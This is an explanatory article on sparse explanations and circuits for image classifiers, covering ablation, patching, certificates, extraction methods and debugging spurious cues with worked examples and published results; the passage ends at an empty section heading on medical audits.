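# Sparse explanations for debugging and auditing image classifiers, and what they can certify

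## What a sparse explanation is and what it would mean to certify one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "digital watch" or "hummingbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no person chose. An engineer cannot tell by reading those numbers why one photo was classified as a watch and another as a bracelet. A sparse explanation is a set of the network's internal parts, or of the picture's pixels, that is small enough for a person to inspect, together with the claim that this set accounts for the decision.

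Engineers use sparse explanations to find and fix faults in classifiers. Auditors would like to use them as evidence about models that others built. Researchers have recently begun to attach certificates to these explanations. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a stated property holds for every case within stated limits, sometimes only with a stated statistical confidence. It covers only that property, so its usefulness depends largely on which property researchers chose to prove.

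### Classifiers and spurious cues

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit or class score, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Earlier layers detect patterns in the image. In a convolutional network, each layer consists of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern (an edge, a patch of fur, often something with no obvious name). A channel's activation records how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. ResNet-101, a widely used convolutional network, has 3,840 channels at the outputs of its four main blocks alone. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares and passes information between them through units called attention heads. A component is any unit that an explanation may include or leave out: a channel, a neuron, an attention head, or a connection between two of these.

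The last layer computes each class's logit by multiplying each activation just below it by a learned weight, then adding up the products and a constant. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used this sum to split each logit into contributions from separate features, then inspected the features by eye. For "hummingbird", one contribution came from bird feeders, which appear in 15% of the training photos. The classifier also labeled photos of a feeder with no bird near it as "hummingbird".

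A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a cue harmful when it alone is enough to make a model predict the class. They screened all thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, and found 322 spurious features in 233 classes. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that in several sports classes, models tend to focus on the person in the photo rather than the object the class is named after.

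Relying on a spurious cue does not necessarily lower a model's test accuracy, because the test photos usually come from the same source and contain the same feeders. Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that classify images by matching them to text. One of its tests uses cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, so each image has two potentially misleading cues. The score is a model's accuracy on its worst combination of car, background and object. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.05 with this score. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this test.

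### Circuits and how to test them

Accuracy doesn't show which cues a classifier uses, so researchers examine how it makes its predictions. A circuit is a sub-network that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour, such as recognising watches. To extract one, they collect a concept dataset (fifty photos of watches, for example) and run an algorithm that keeps the network components that matter most on those images. An attribution map scores each pixel in a single image by its influence on the prediction. Keeping only the top-scoring pixels turns the map into a sparse explanation.

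The usual way to test a circuit is to ablate, or switch off, every component outside it. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over some set of images. The circuit is sufficient if the model still gives the right answer, or its original answer.

An invented watch detector shows how this goes. It has three components, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and they respond to a dial, a strap and a wrist. Its margin is the logit for "watch" minus the logit of the nearest rival:

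margin = 2 × dial + 0.5 × strap + 1.5 × wrist − 1.6

A positive margin means the label is "watch". The wrist has a large weight because most watches in the training photos were on somebody's arm. Over a mixed collection of photos, the average activations are 0.1 for the dial, 0.2 for the strap and 0.4 for the wrist.

On a photo of a watch being worn, all three activations are 1 and the margin is 2.4. If we keep only the dial, zero ablation gives a margin of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Mean ablation instead sets the strap and wrist to their average activations, which add 0.1 and 0.6, so the margin is 1.1. The circuit {dial} therefore passes under both methods. The circuit {wrist} fails under zero ablation, with a margin of −0.1, but passes under mean ablation, with a margin of 0.2.

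| Photo | Full model | {dial}, zero ablation | {dial}, mean ablation | {wrist}, zero ablation | {wrist}, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch on a wrist (dial 1, strap 1, wrist 1) | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bracelet on a wrist (dial 0, strap 1, wrist 1) | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Both verdicts on {wrist} are calculated correctly. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a network into states far from its normal ones. Mean ablation keeps the network closer to its normal states, but it removes only the information that varies across the images and preserves whatever is constant. In the watch detector, the average dial and average strap together contribute 0.3, which lifts {wrist} over the threshold. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the wrist is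 enough for the decision when the other features are set to zero, while mean ablation tests whether it is enough when they are set to their averages.

The second row of the table is more troubling. The model labels a bracelet as a watch, with a margin of 0.4, while the circuit {dial} classifies the same photo correctly. The circuit is more accurate than the model it came from, but it fails to describe the model on the very photo where the fault appears. Anyone who looked only at the circuit would conclude that the model recognizes watches by their dials.

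Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) extracted a circuit for digital watches from ResNet-101. Their method kept channels that respond to watch faces. It abstained on channels that respond mostly to hands and wrists, meaning the evidence was too unstable to certify anything about them, and left them out of the circuit. Across a hundred ImageNet classes, circuits of this kind reached 95% accuracy on photos where the full model reached 78%, so the circuit was right and the model wrong on at least 17% of the photos.

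That is good sufficiency if the standard is the right answer. It is not faithfulness in the strict sense, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, however, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) call a circuit faithful if it preserves the model's performance on a task to within a tolerance, and they extract their circuits from photos the model already classifies correctly. By that definition, {dial} is a faithful circuit.

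It is also the explanation most people would expect, but that does not make it faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending. With three components, one can check faithfulness by hand. In a real network, nobody observes the reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason.

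Patching is a proxy that tests the wrist's effect directly. It replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on another input, to see what depends on it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each photo with a copy with one cue removed, and count the cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers that class's logit, whether or not the label changes. In the watch photo, patching in the wrist activation from a copy without the wrist lowers the margin from 2.4 to 0.9. In the bracelet photo, the same patch lowers it from 0.4 to −1.1, which corrects the error.

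The result depends on how the copy is made, though. Żukowska and colleagues erase the object and keep the background. In the watch photo, this would remove the dial and strap but leave the bare arm. The wrist activation is 1 in both pictures, so patching it changes nothing, and the wrist is left out of the circuit. They intend this, since they want circuits for objects and not for backgrounds, but it makes theirs the wrong test for finding a background cue.

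### Five claims that are easy to confuse

When a person puts forward {dial} as the explanation of the watch detector, they may have any of these claims in mind:

1. A second extraction, with slightly different photos or another random seed, would turn up the same explanation. This is stability.
2. The explanation matches the model on the inputs that somebody tested.
3. The explanation matches the model on every input in some region, for instance on every image within a small distance of a given photo.
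4. The explanation means what people say it means, so that the "dial" component really does respond to dials.
5. The model is free of a certain fault, such as calling bracelets watches.

Certificates exist for stability and for matching over a region. Anani and colleagues guarantee that a component's place in the circuit survives a limited number of edits to the concept dataset. That number is the certified radius (for guarantees about inputs, the radius is a distance between images). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) bounds the gap between a circuit's output and the model's using a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs in a region or to find a counterexample. Neither guarantee covers the claim an auditor would most like to have, which is the claim about the fault.

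Suppose a certificate guarantees that the explanation will remain {dial} if any five watch photos are replaced. This guarantee covers only the extraction, which reliably leaves out the wrist. The classifier still gives the wrist a weight of 1.5 and still labels the bracelet a watch.

Matching on tests does no better if the tests are all photos of watches, because the model and circuit give the same label on all fifty. One photo of a bracelet would have exposed the difference, but people rarely add bracelets to a set of watch photos unless they already suspect that the wrist affects the label. A circuit can also match the model well on average but poorly on single inputs. Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit in the language model GPT-2, the one that chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They found that it reproduces the model's behaviour on average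 but not on many individual sentences.

A proof over a region covers infinitely many images instead of fifty photos, but a circuit that provably matches the model also reproduces the model's errors. In a region where all three activations stay between 0.9 and 1, the full margin is at least 2.0 and the margin of {dial} under zero ablation is at least 0.2, so both give the label "watch" on every image. The bracelet, with its dial at 0, lies outside this region. If we widen the region to include it, a proof that {dial} gives the model's labels must fail, because the labels differ there. Somebody will then look for a larger circuit that does match. The set of all three components matches the model on every possible input, so it also mislabels the bracelet as a watch.

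The numbers above do not depend on whether a component is named correctly. They would be the same if the "dial" component responded to any round face, including wall clocks. Checking a name requires other evidence, such as the images that activate the component most. Correctly naming the dial component would also not change the wrist's role.

### What debuggers and auditors need

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone involved wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, in which the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Debugging is their standard example of a cooperative setting. Someone debugging a classifier needs a useful lead. If {wrist} passes under mean ablation, an engineer has enough reason to photograph some bracelets,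 and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. It hardly matters that zero ablation would have missed this lead.

The disagreement between the two ablations is a serious problem for an auditor, who needs evidence that would survive a challenge. One analyst reports that the wrist alone cannot produce the label, another reports that it can, and neither has made a mistake. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such disagreements occur for a small version of GPT-2 on a single task. It varied the extraction settings within the range of published practice and used a fixed rule to translate each resulting circuit into the kind of statement that the EU AI Act's technical documentation calls for. Out of 7,561 statements, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed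 it in the late layers. Nobody has shown that the figure is the same for image classifiers. Peer review does not seem to remove the problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviewed papers with contradictory accounts of one mechanism, which a third paper later found to be partly correct and not comparable with each other.

Those disagreements arise between people acting in good faith, but a company under audit also has a reason to prefer one answer. The owner of the watch detector could submit {dial} with results showing that it passes under both ablations and a certificate that it is stable, and every number in the submission would be correct.

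## Extracting a small sub-network from an image classifier

The watch detector has three components, so a person could test all eight possible circuits by hand. A network with 3,840 channels has 2^3840 possible circuits, too many to test, so researchers need another way to find a good one. Some methods score every component and keep the highest scorers. Others train a mask that switches components on and off, or test the network's connections one at a time.

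### Scoring components

People traced the first circuits in image classifiers by hand. In one, a channel that responds to cars takes input from channels for windows, wheels and car bodies. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justified picking those connections over others, and how much of the car channel's behaviour would survive without the rest. They framed this as an optimisation problem of finding the set of connections, up to a given size, that best preserves the channel's activations when all other connections are set to zero. The connections in the set keep their original weights, so the circuit is part of the existing network and not a retrained copy.

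Solving this exactly would again mean trying every set. Hamblin and colleagues instead scored each connection and kept those with the highest scores. One of their scores is the absolute value of an activation times its gradient, the rate at which the target changes as that activation changes. This score estimates how far the target would move if the activation fell to zero.

On the photo of a watch being worn, all three activations in the watch detector are 1, so activation alone can't rank the components. The gradients of the margin are the weights, so the scores are 2 for the dial, 0.5 for the strap and 1.5 for the wrist. Keeping one component gives {dial}, and keeping two gives {dial, wrist}.

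These scores are exact because the margin is a weighted sum. In a real network they are straight-line approximations, and they estimate the effect of removing one component while everything else stays in place, whereas extraction removes thousands at once. Hamblin and colleagues also tried removing connections in rounds and recomputing the scores after each round, but this worked about as well as scoring once. They tested 60 channels in each of five networks by measuring how closely each channel's activations in the circuit matched those in the original network over 2,000 photos. All the gradient-based scores beat a score based only on the size of the weights.

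*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) extracts sub-networks for concepts rather than single channels. The user supplies a few example images, and the method traces which neurons depend on which from layer to layer, again by combining activations with gradients. In a network trained on CatFish, a dataset where it is known how larger concepts are composed of smaller ones, the method recovered those relationships.

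Anani and colleagues build their certificates on a simple version of this approach. They use photos of one class to score the channels at the outputs of ResNet's blocks, by average activation, gradient-based relevance or the channel's rank on each photo. Then they keep the same top fraction in every layer and set the rest to zero. Ranking within each layer leaves some channels in every layer, whereas a single ranking for the whole network could remove all the channels in a layer.

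To choose the fraction, Anani and colleagues tried a range of values and found that accuracy rises, peaks and then falls as the fraction grows. Very small circuits lack channels that the class needs, and large ones include channels for competing classes and spurious cues. They report the sizes at the peak. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) sets a minimum accuracy instead. For each of the thousand categories that the older network AlexNet recognises, Andrade and Konkle removed the lowest-scoring weights until accuracy fell below the minimum. The circuits kept 90.9% of the network's average accuracy, but also about half of its weights. Removing the other half shifted the overall level of each category's output, so Andrade and Konkle had to refit one constant per circuit.

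Scoring needs far less computation than the other approaches. It takes one forward and one backward pass per photo, followed by a sort. Andrade and Konkle found that four photos per category were enough for a stable ranking, and Hamblin and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

### Learning a mask

A score judges each component on its own, while a learned mask judges the whole set together. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, learned masks for DeiT-III, a vision transformer that Zhang divides into 74,160 components. Most of these are single neurons or single numbers passed between layers. Each component i gets a mask number m_i. If m_i is positive, the component stays, and otherwise the mask applies mean ablation to it, using its average at the same position in the image. Training leaves the network's own weights alone and adjusts only the mask numbers,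 to minimise

loss = average over photos of CE(z, y) + λ × Σ σ(m_i)

The first term measures disagreement with the full model. Here z holds the logits of the class in question and its strongest rival, both computed with the mask applied. The target y is 1 if the full model assigns the photo to the class and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. If M is the class's logit minus its rival's, the penalty is ln(1 + e^−M) when y is 1 and ln(1 + e^M) when y is 0. It is close to zero when the circuit matches the full model's decision by a wide margin, and it grows with the size of M when the circuit gives the opposite decision.

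The second term penalizes the size of the sub-network. The sigmoid function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the sum is a smoothed count of the components that the mask keeps. A plain count would change only in jumps, so the training algorithm would have no slope to follow. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang uses 0.00004 and confines each m_i to the range from −1 to 1. Moving a thousand components from the top of that range to the bottom lowers the penalty by about 0.018, so dropping them lowers the total loss if it raises the average cross-entropy by less than that.

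The extracted circuit depends on whether the target is the model's own decision or the correct label. For example, the watch detector classifies the photo of the bracelet as a watch. Under mean ablation, the photo's margin is −0.9 with {dial} and 0 with {dial, wrist}.

| Target for the bracelet photo | Cross-entropy of {dial} | Cross-entropy of {dial, wrist} |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label ("not a watch") | 0.34 | 0.69 |
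| Model's own decision ("watch") | 1.24 | 0.69 |

Because the wrist causes the mistake, training on the model's decisions pulls it into the circuit, whereas training on labels would push it out. Training on decisions only does this if the training photos include some bracelets, or something else that the model mistakes for a watch. Zhang trains each mask on equal numbers of photos from the class and from other classes, which at least makes it possible for such mistakes to appear.

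On new photos, half from the class and half from other classes, the circuits made the same decision as DeiT-III about 90% of the time, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. Each class needs its own training run, with 45 passes through the photos. For a class with 1,300 training photos, a typical number in ImageNet, that means running an image forward and backward through the network about 117,000 times.

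### Testing connections one at a time

One can also extract a whole circuit by patching every connection in turn. Żukowska and colleagues brought this approach from language models to vision transformers in April 2026 with Vi-CD. The circuit's components are connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. In a transformer, each head or block adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that all later parts take as input. Because the total is a sum, one can change what one later part receives from one earlier part without altering the other connections.

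To extract a circuit for zebras, Vi-CD works as follows:

1. Collect 128 photos that the model correctly classifies as zebras.
2. Make a copy of each photo without the zebra. One program finds the animal's outline, and another fills the hole with plausible background, which is known as inpainting.
3. Run the model on the photos and on the copies, and store what every connection carries in each case.
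4. Pick a connection and patch it, so that it carries its value from the inpainted copy while the model processes the original photo.
5. Check the logit difference that measures how strongly the model favours "zebra". If it moves by less than a set threshold, drop the connection from the circuit and leave the patch in place. Otherwise, undo the patch.
6. Go on to the next connection.

Because the patches stay in place, Vi-CD tests each connection within the shrinking circuit, whereas a one-off score would measure its importance in the full network. If two connections carry the same information, Vi-CD can remove the first without any effect but must then keep the second. Which one it keeps can depend on the order of testing, so circuits from repeated runs overlap but aren't identical. Vi-CD also removes connections that carry only background, such as the wrist in the watch detector.

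Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from research on language models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once, without patching any of them, by multiplying the difference between each connection's two values by a gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two versions of the input, so it depends less on the network being nearly linear. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, Vi-CD's circuits classified photos of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. EAP-IG, the best of the alternatives, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy, and EAP did hardly better than removing connections at random. Vi-CD also did clearly better on OpenCLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text.

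The accuracy in this comparison is the share of zebra photos that the circuit labels "zebra", so a circuit that labeled every photo "zebra" would score 100%. Two other results make it unlikely that the circuits are this trivial. When Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes, the merged circuit could tell photos of the two classes apart without further training. They also used circuits to make OpenCLIP much less likely to be misled by words written on a photo, and using random connections instead did not work nearly as well.

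All this patching takes time. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes 2,041 connections under the paper's rules for which parts can be connected. There would be roughly 12 times as many if the method did not treat all the heads in a layer as sharing one input. Vi-CD has to patch each connection at least once, so with 128 photos a single circuit takes about 260,000 runs of the model, and more if several thresholds must be tried. Żukowska and colleagues describe this computation as a practical limitation for the largest models.

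### How small the circuits are

Papers usually give the size of a circuit as a percentage, but absolute numbers give a better idea of how much a person would have to read.

| Circuit | What counts as a component | Total | Share kept | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues, ResNet-101, top-scoring channels | Channel | 3,840 | 70% | about 2,700 |
| Anani and colleagues, ResNet-101, certified | Channel | 3,840 | 34% | about 1,300 |
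| Zhang, DeiT-III | Mostly single neurons and numbers passed between layers | 74,160 | 15% | about 11,100 |
| Żukowska and colleagues, ViT-B | Connection between heads and blocks | 2,041 | under 10% | up to about 200 |

The counts in the ResNet-101 rows include only the channels at the outputs of the network's four main blocks and are based on the assumption that every layer keeps the same share of its channels. They still exceed a thousand for a single class.

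The table does not show that Vi-CD's circuits are simpler, even though they look by far the smallest. Vi-CD treats a whole MLP block as one sender, and in ViT-B each block has 3,072 hidden neurons. A connection from the block carries 768 numbers for every square of the image. From two hundred connections, an engineer can learn how information about zebras travels through the network, but not which neurons inside the blocks respond to stripes. Zhang's circuits identify individual neurons, which is largely why they have so many components.

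The circuit's size also depends on the search settings. On 20 classes, Zhang's circuits shrank from 20.6% to 7.5% of the components as λ rose from 0.00002 to 0.00008. For 18 of the 20 classes, a circuit trained with the highest λ matched the model's decisions as well as one trained with the usual λ and then trimmed, with about half as many components. The 15% in the table is therefore more than necessary. Even when Zhang chose the best of the three settings for each class, the circuits averaged 9.2% of the components, or about 6,800.

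Nearly 2,000 of these components appear in at least 90% of the hundred class circuits that Zhang extracted from DeiT-III. The model presumably needs them for almost any photo, so they would tell a reader little about how it recognizes alligators in particular.

Even so, a large circuit can identify the weights a class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights, and its accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%, with the removed weights elsewhere still at zero. Across all hundred classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number in other classes' circuits or in random parts of the network undid at most 42%. This is good evidence that the circuits contain the weights their classes depend on,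 but 11,000 components are still hard to understand.

### Reading and labelling components

A person would need 185 hours to read one of Zhang's circuits at one minute per component. In practice, people look at a few components in each layer, usually those with the highest activations or scores. But researchers measure accuracy and agreement for the whole circuit, so these figures do not apply to the few components people look at. In the watch detector, {dial, wrist} matches the model's margins more closely than {dial} does, but someone who looks only at the top-scoring component, the dial, will miss the wrist.

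Channels are not labeled, so people usually infer what a channel detects from a feature picture. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) defines this as the input that activates a unit most. Searching the training set gives a real photo. Searching all possible images, by adjusting pixels step by step, gives a synthetic picture that often looks like a repeated texture. Anani and colleagues present pictures of the most active channels in each layer as their evidence for what their digital-watch circuit detects. Such pictures show only what activates a channel most, so a channel that responds strongly to dials and moderately to wrists would look as if it detected only dials.

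Neurons in vision transformers are harder to label, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by training sparse autoencoders, in the hope of finding features that each stand for one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds the activations in one layer from only a few of them at a time.

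Kim and colleagues tested this by mixing pictures of features with pictures of ordinary neurons and rating whether each had a clear meaning, without knowing which kind it was. They also asked 16 people from outside the field to rate the pictures. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. The ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features respond to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

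Kim and colleagues then labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer in three models. Besides the photo that most activated a feature, the raters needed to see which square of the image activated it and for which classes it was most active. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single square, so the label "corner detector" would be wrong for any corner that straddles two squares. The researchers cross-checked their labels but say that some subjectivity is unavoidable. Most features remain unlabelled, since a single layer can have thousands.

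Labelling the features in a circuit can turn it into a readable diagram. Kim and colleagues start in the last layer and pick the three features that matter most for the class. They then work backwards, picking the three features in each earlier layer that contribute most to those already picked. This takes a few seconds per image. For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain features for the colour green, layer 6 has features for round shapes, and layer 8 has features for round fruit. Layer 9 has a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths.

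Larger circuits of this kind reproduce much of the model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the class score a circuit recovered when they set every feature outside it to the median activation. Circuits in the standard vision transformer recovered 94% on average across a range of sizes, compared with 61% for circuits made of neurons. Because the 94% is an average across sizes, it does not measure how much a diagram with three features per layer explains.

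Sparse autoencoders also fail to rebuild the activations perfectly. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation unexplained, and they carried the remainder through the circuit as a separate error term that nobody can label. This term is not always negligible. In their diagram for a feature that detects the left side of objects, the error term from an earlier layer is one of the contributing components.

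## Finding and repairing faults with sparse explanations

An engineer can repair a classifier without understanding all 11,000 components of a circuit. One suspicious component is enough to start with, provided the engineer can test it on images. Images are necessary because a component may respond strongly to wrists without ever changing a label, and a diagram of the circuit doesn't show whether it changes any.

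### The debugging loop

Published repairs follow roughly the same steps, though few papers carry out all of them:

1. Extract a sparse explanation for a class or for a group of mistakes.
2. Look at what activates its components.
3. Form a hypothesis about a spurious cue, for example that a bare wrist pushes the label towards "watch".
4. Test the hypothesis on altered or newly collected images that differ in the cue and in as little else as possible.
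5. If the hypothesis holds, edit the network or retrain it.
6. Measure again on the images that the cue had misled, and also on ordinary images.

To test the watch detector, the engineer could photograph the same bracelet on an arm and on a table. The margin is 0.4 on the arm and −1.1 on the table, the same drop that patching the wrist activation produced. These two photos would establish the fault even if the engineer had guessed the cue without extracting any circuit.

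The obvious edit is to set the wrist's weight to zero. The bracelet's margin is then −1.1 on the arm as well, and the worn watch still gets the right label, with a margin of 0.9. But if a cuff covers half the dial (activation 0.5), the edit lowers the margin from 1.4 to −0.1, and the classifier no longer labels the watch correctly. The wrist was a spurious cue that often led to the right answer, so removing it causes new errors, which show up only on ordinary photos.

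### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, changed the classifier itself so that there would be less to read. In ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, the last layer gives each class a weight for every one of 2,048 features. Wong and colleagues kept the features, discarded the last layer and fitted a new one with the elastic net, a standard statistical method for linear models with few non-zero weights. In its simplest form, where the model predicts a number, the elastic net chooses the weights β_j that minimise

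(1/2N) × Σ (prediction − target)² + λ × [α × Σ |β_j| + ((1 − α)/2) × Σ β_j²]

The first sum runs over the N training images and penalises errors. The second part penalises weights, and its absolute-value terms push many of them to exactly zero, because a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Raising λ produces increasingly sparse layers, and the engineer picks one of them.

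With 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. It fell more on a dataset of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

The largest weights of the original layer are a poor summary of how it decides, so reading only those weights is not a good way to avoid this drawback. When Wong and colleagues restricted the original layer to its ten largest weights per class, it reached 58.5% accuracy, and without those ten it still reached 55.2%. The sparse layer reached 69.8% with only its ten largest weights per class and 10.8% without them.

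People were also better at predicting the sparse version's output. Crowd workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for some class, with their weights but without the class name. They then picked which of three photos the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the features convey something about the model, although picking one of three photos is easier than spotting a fault.

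The workers looked for spurious cues by examining photos from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They described what the photos had in common and judged whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. Their answers were only hypotheses, so Wong and colleagues tested some of them by editing photos. Adding a chain-link fence produced the label "ballplayer", and adding water produced "snorkel". These edits consistently fooled the classifier with the sparse layer but fooled the original only sometimes. Replacing the last layer creates a new classifier, so an engineer who intends to keep the original has to repeat the test on it.

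An example from text classification shows why a repaired model should be inspected again. An earlier classifier of toxic comments treated mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, so other researchers trained a second version, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. Using a sparse last layer, Wong and colleagues saw that the repair had reversed the fault, and such words now counted as evidence against toxicity. When they added the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic, the label flipped in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and in 62.2% with the original one.

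Subgroup testing, which measures accuracy separately for comments that do and don't mention a group, could also have found this. Researchers had used it to measure the bias in the first classifier, but they had to collect group labels beforehand, whereas the sparse layer suggested which word to try.

### Deleting the suspicious features

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, short for "spurious human-interpretable feature trimming", in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). It deletes the suspicious features that a sparse last layer leaves in place. They built a classifier on the small language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so no test on similar biographies could have revealed whether the classifier used profession or gender.

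They extracted a circuit of 67 sparse-autoencoder features, read the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. After setting those 55 to zero, they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group, out of these four, where it did worst.

| Classifier | Needs labelled examples that separate gender from profession? | Accuracy on the worst group |
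|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | No | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training on the original biographies | No | 89.0% |
| Deleting the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender | Yes | 62.9% |
| Training on the balanced set | Yes | 91.9% |

The simpler method, in the last row, performs best, so training on biographies of male nurses and female professors is the better choice for anyone who can collect them. SHIFT is for cases where nobody can, and it recovers most of the improvement. But Marks and colleagues had built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue, so they tested repairing the fault more than finding it. Researchers study fault-finding in trials with deliberately planted faults.

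The repair also requires features that people can interpret. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that deleted ordinary neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reached 88.5% on the worst group, without further training, by using autoencoders specialised in rare concepts. However, it chose which features to delete by measuring their effect on the balanced set, so it lost SHIFT's main advantage of not needing one.

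Labels of that kind also seem to reduce the human's work. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used such labels to shortlist features, then used a language model to select those interpretable enough to delete. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies.

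SHIFT was inspired by image research that switched off unwanted attention heads in CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP is an open version of. Its closest image counterpart is a test by Kim and colleagues on seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, such as the graffiti that often appears in training photos for "freight car". For each class, they built a circuit with three features per layer from a single photo, looked for the feature that responded to the cue, and switched it off.

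They then compared photos of the real class with photos that contained only the cue, such as graffiti with no train. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random photo of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a random photo of graffiti alone. The average AUC over the classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues that analyses all of a class's training photos, reached 0.917 with the same overall accuracy. Switching off one feature found in one photo takes less work, but it achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement and still left about one pair in ten in the wrong order.

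### When deleting components is not enough

Pruning can look successful while leaving most of the fault in place. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined a classifier that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks. Their method, SemanticLens, collects the image crops that activate each neuron most and passes them through a model trained on both images and text, so an engineer can search for neurons by typing a word such as "ruler".

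The search found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers slightly towards "melanoma". In one repair, Dreyer and colleagues pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer below the output. In another, they retrained the network after removing photos with these artefacts and pasting artificial versions at random onto the remaining photos, so that the artefacts were no longer associated with either diagnosis.

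On clean photos, both repairs raised accuracy slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues also tested the repairs on misleading photos, which they made by pasting rulers and plasters from other photos onto clean ones or by tinting the skin red. The pruned network was nearly as sensitive to these changes as before, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless marks by more than 20%. Only retraining reduced the sensitivity by much. Presumably other neurons also carried information about redness, mixed with things the labels didn't cover.

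The direction of the error is also odd. If red skin is evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make harmless marks easier to classify, but it made them harder. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from real inflammation, or the label "red skin" may describe the neurons badly. Either way, nobody could have predicted the result from the neurons' names.

The simpler repair was better here, and it hardly depended on the neurons. Earlier studies had already reported rulers, plasters and red skin as misleading cues, so an engineer could have started by pasting them onto training photos. SemanticLens did help find the training photos that contained these cues.

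### Audits of medical classifiers

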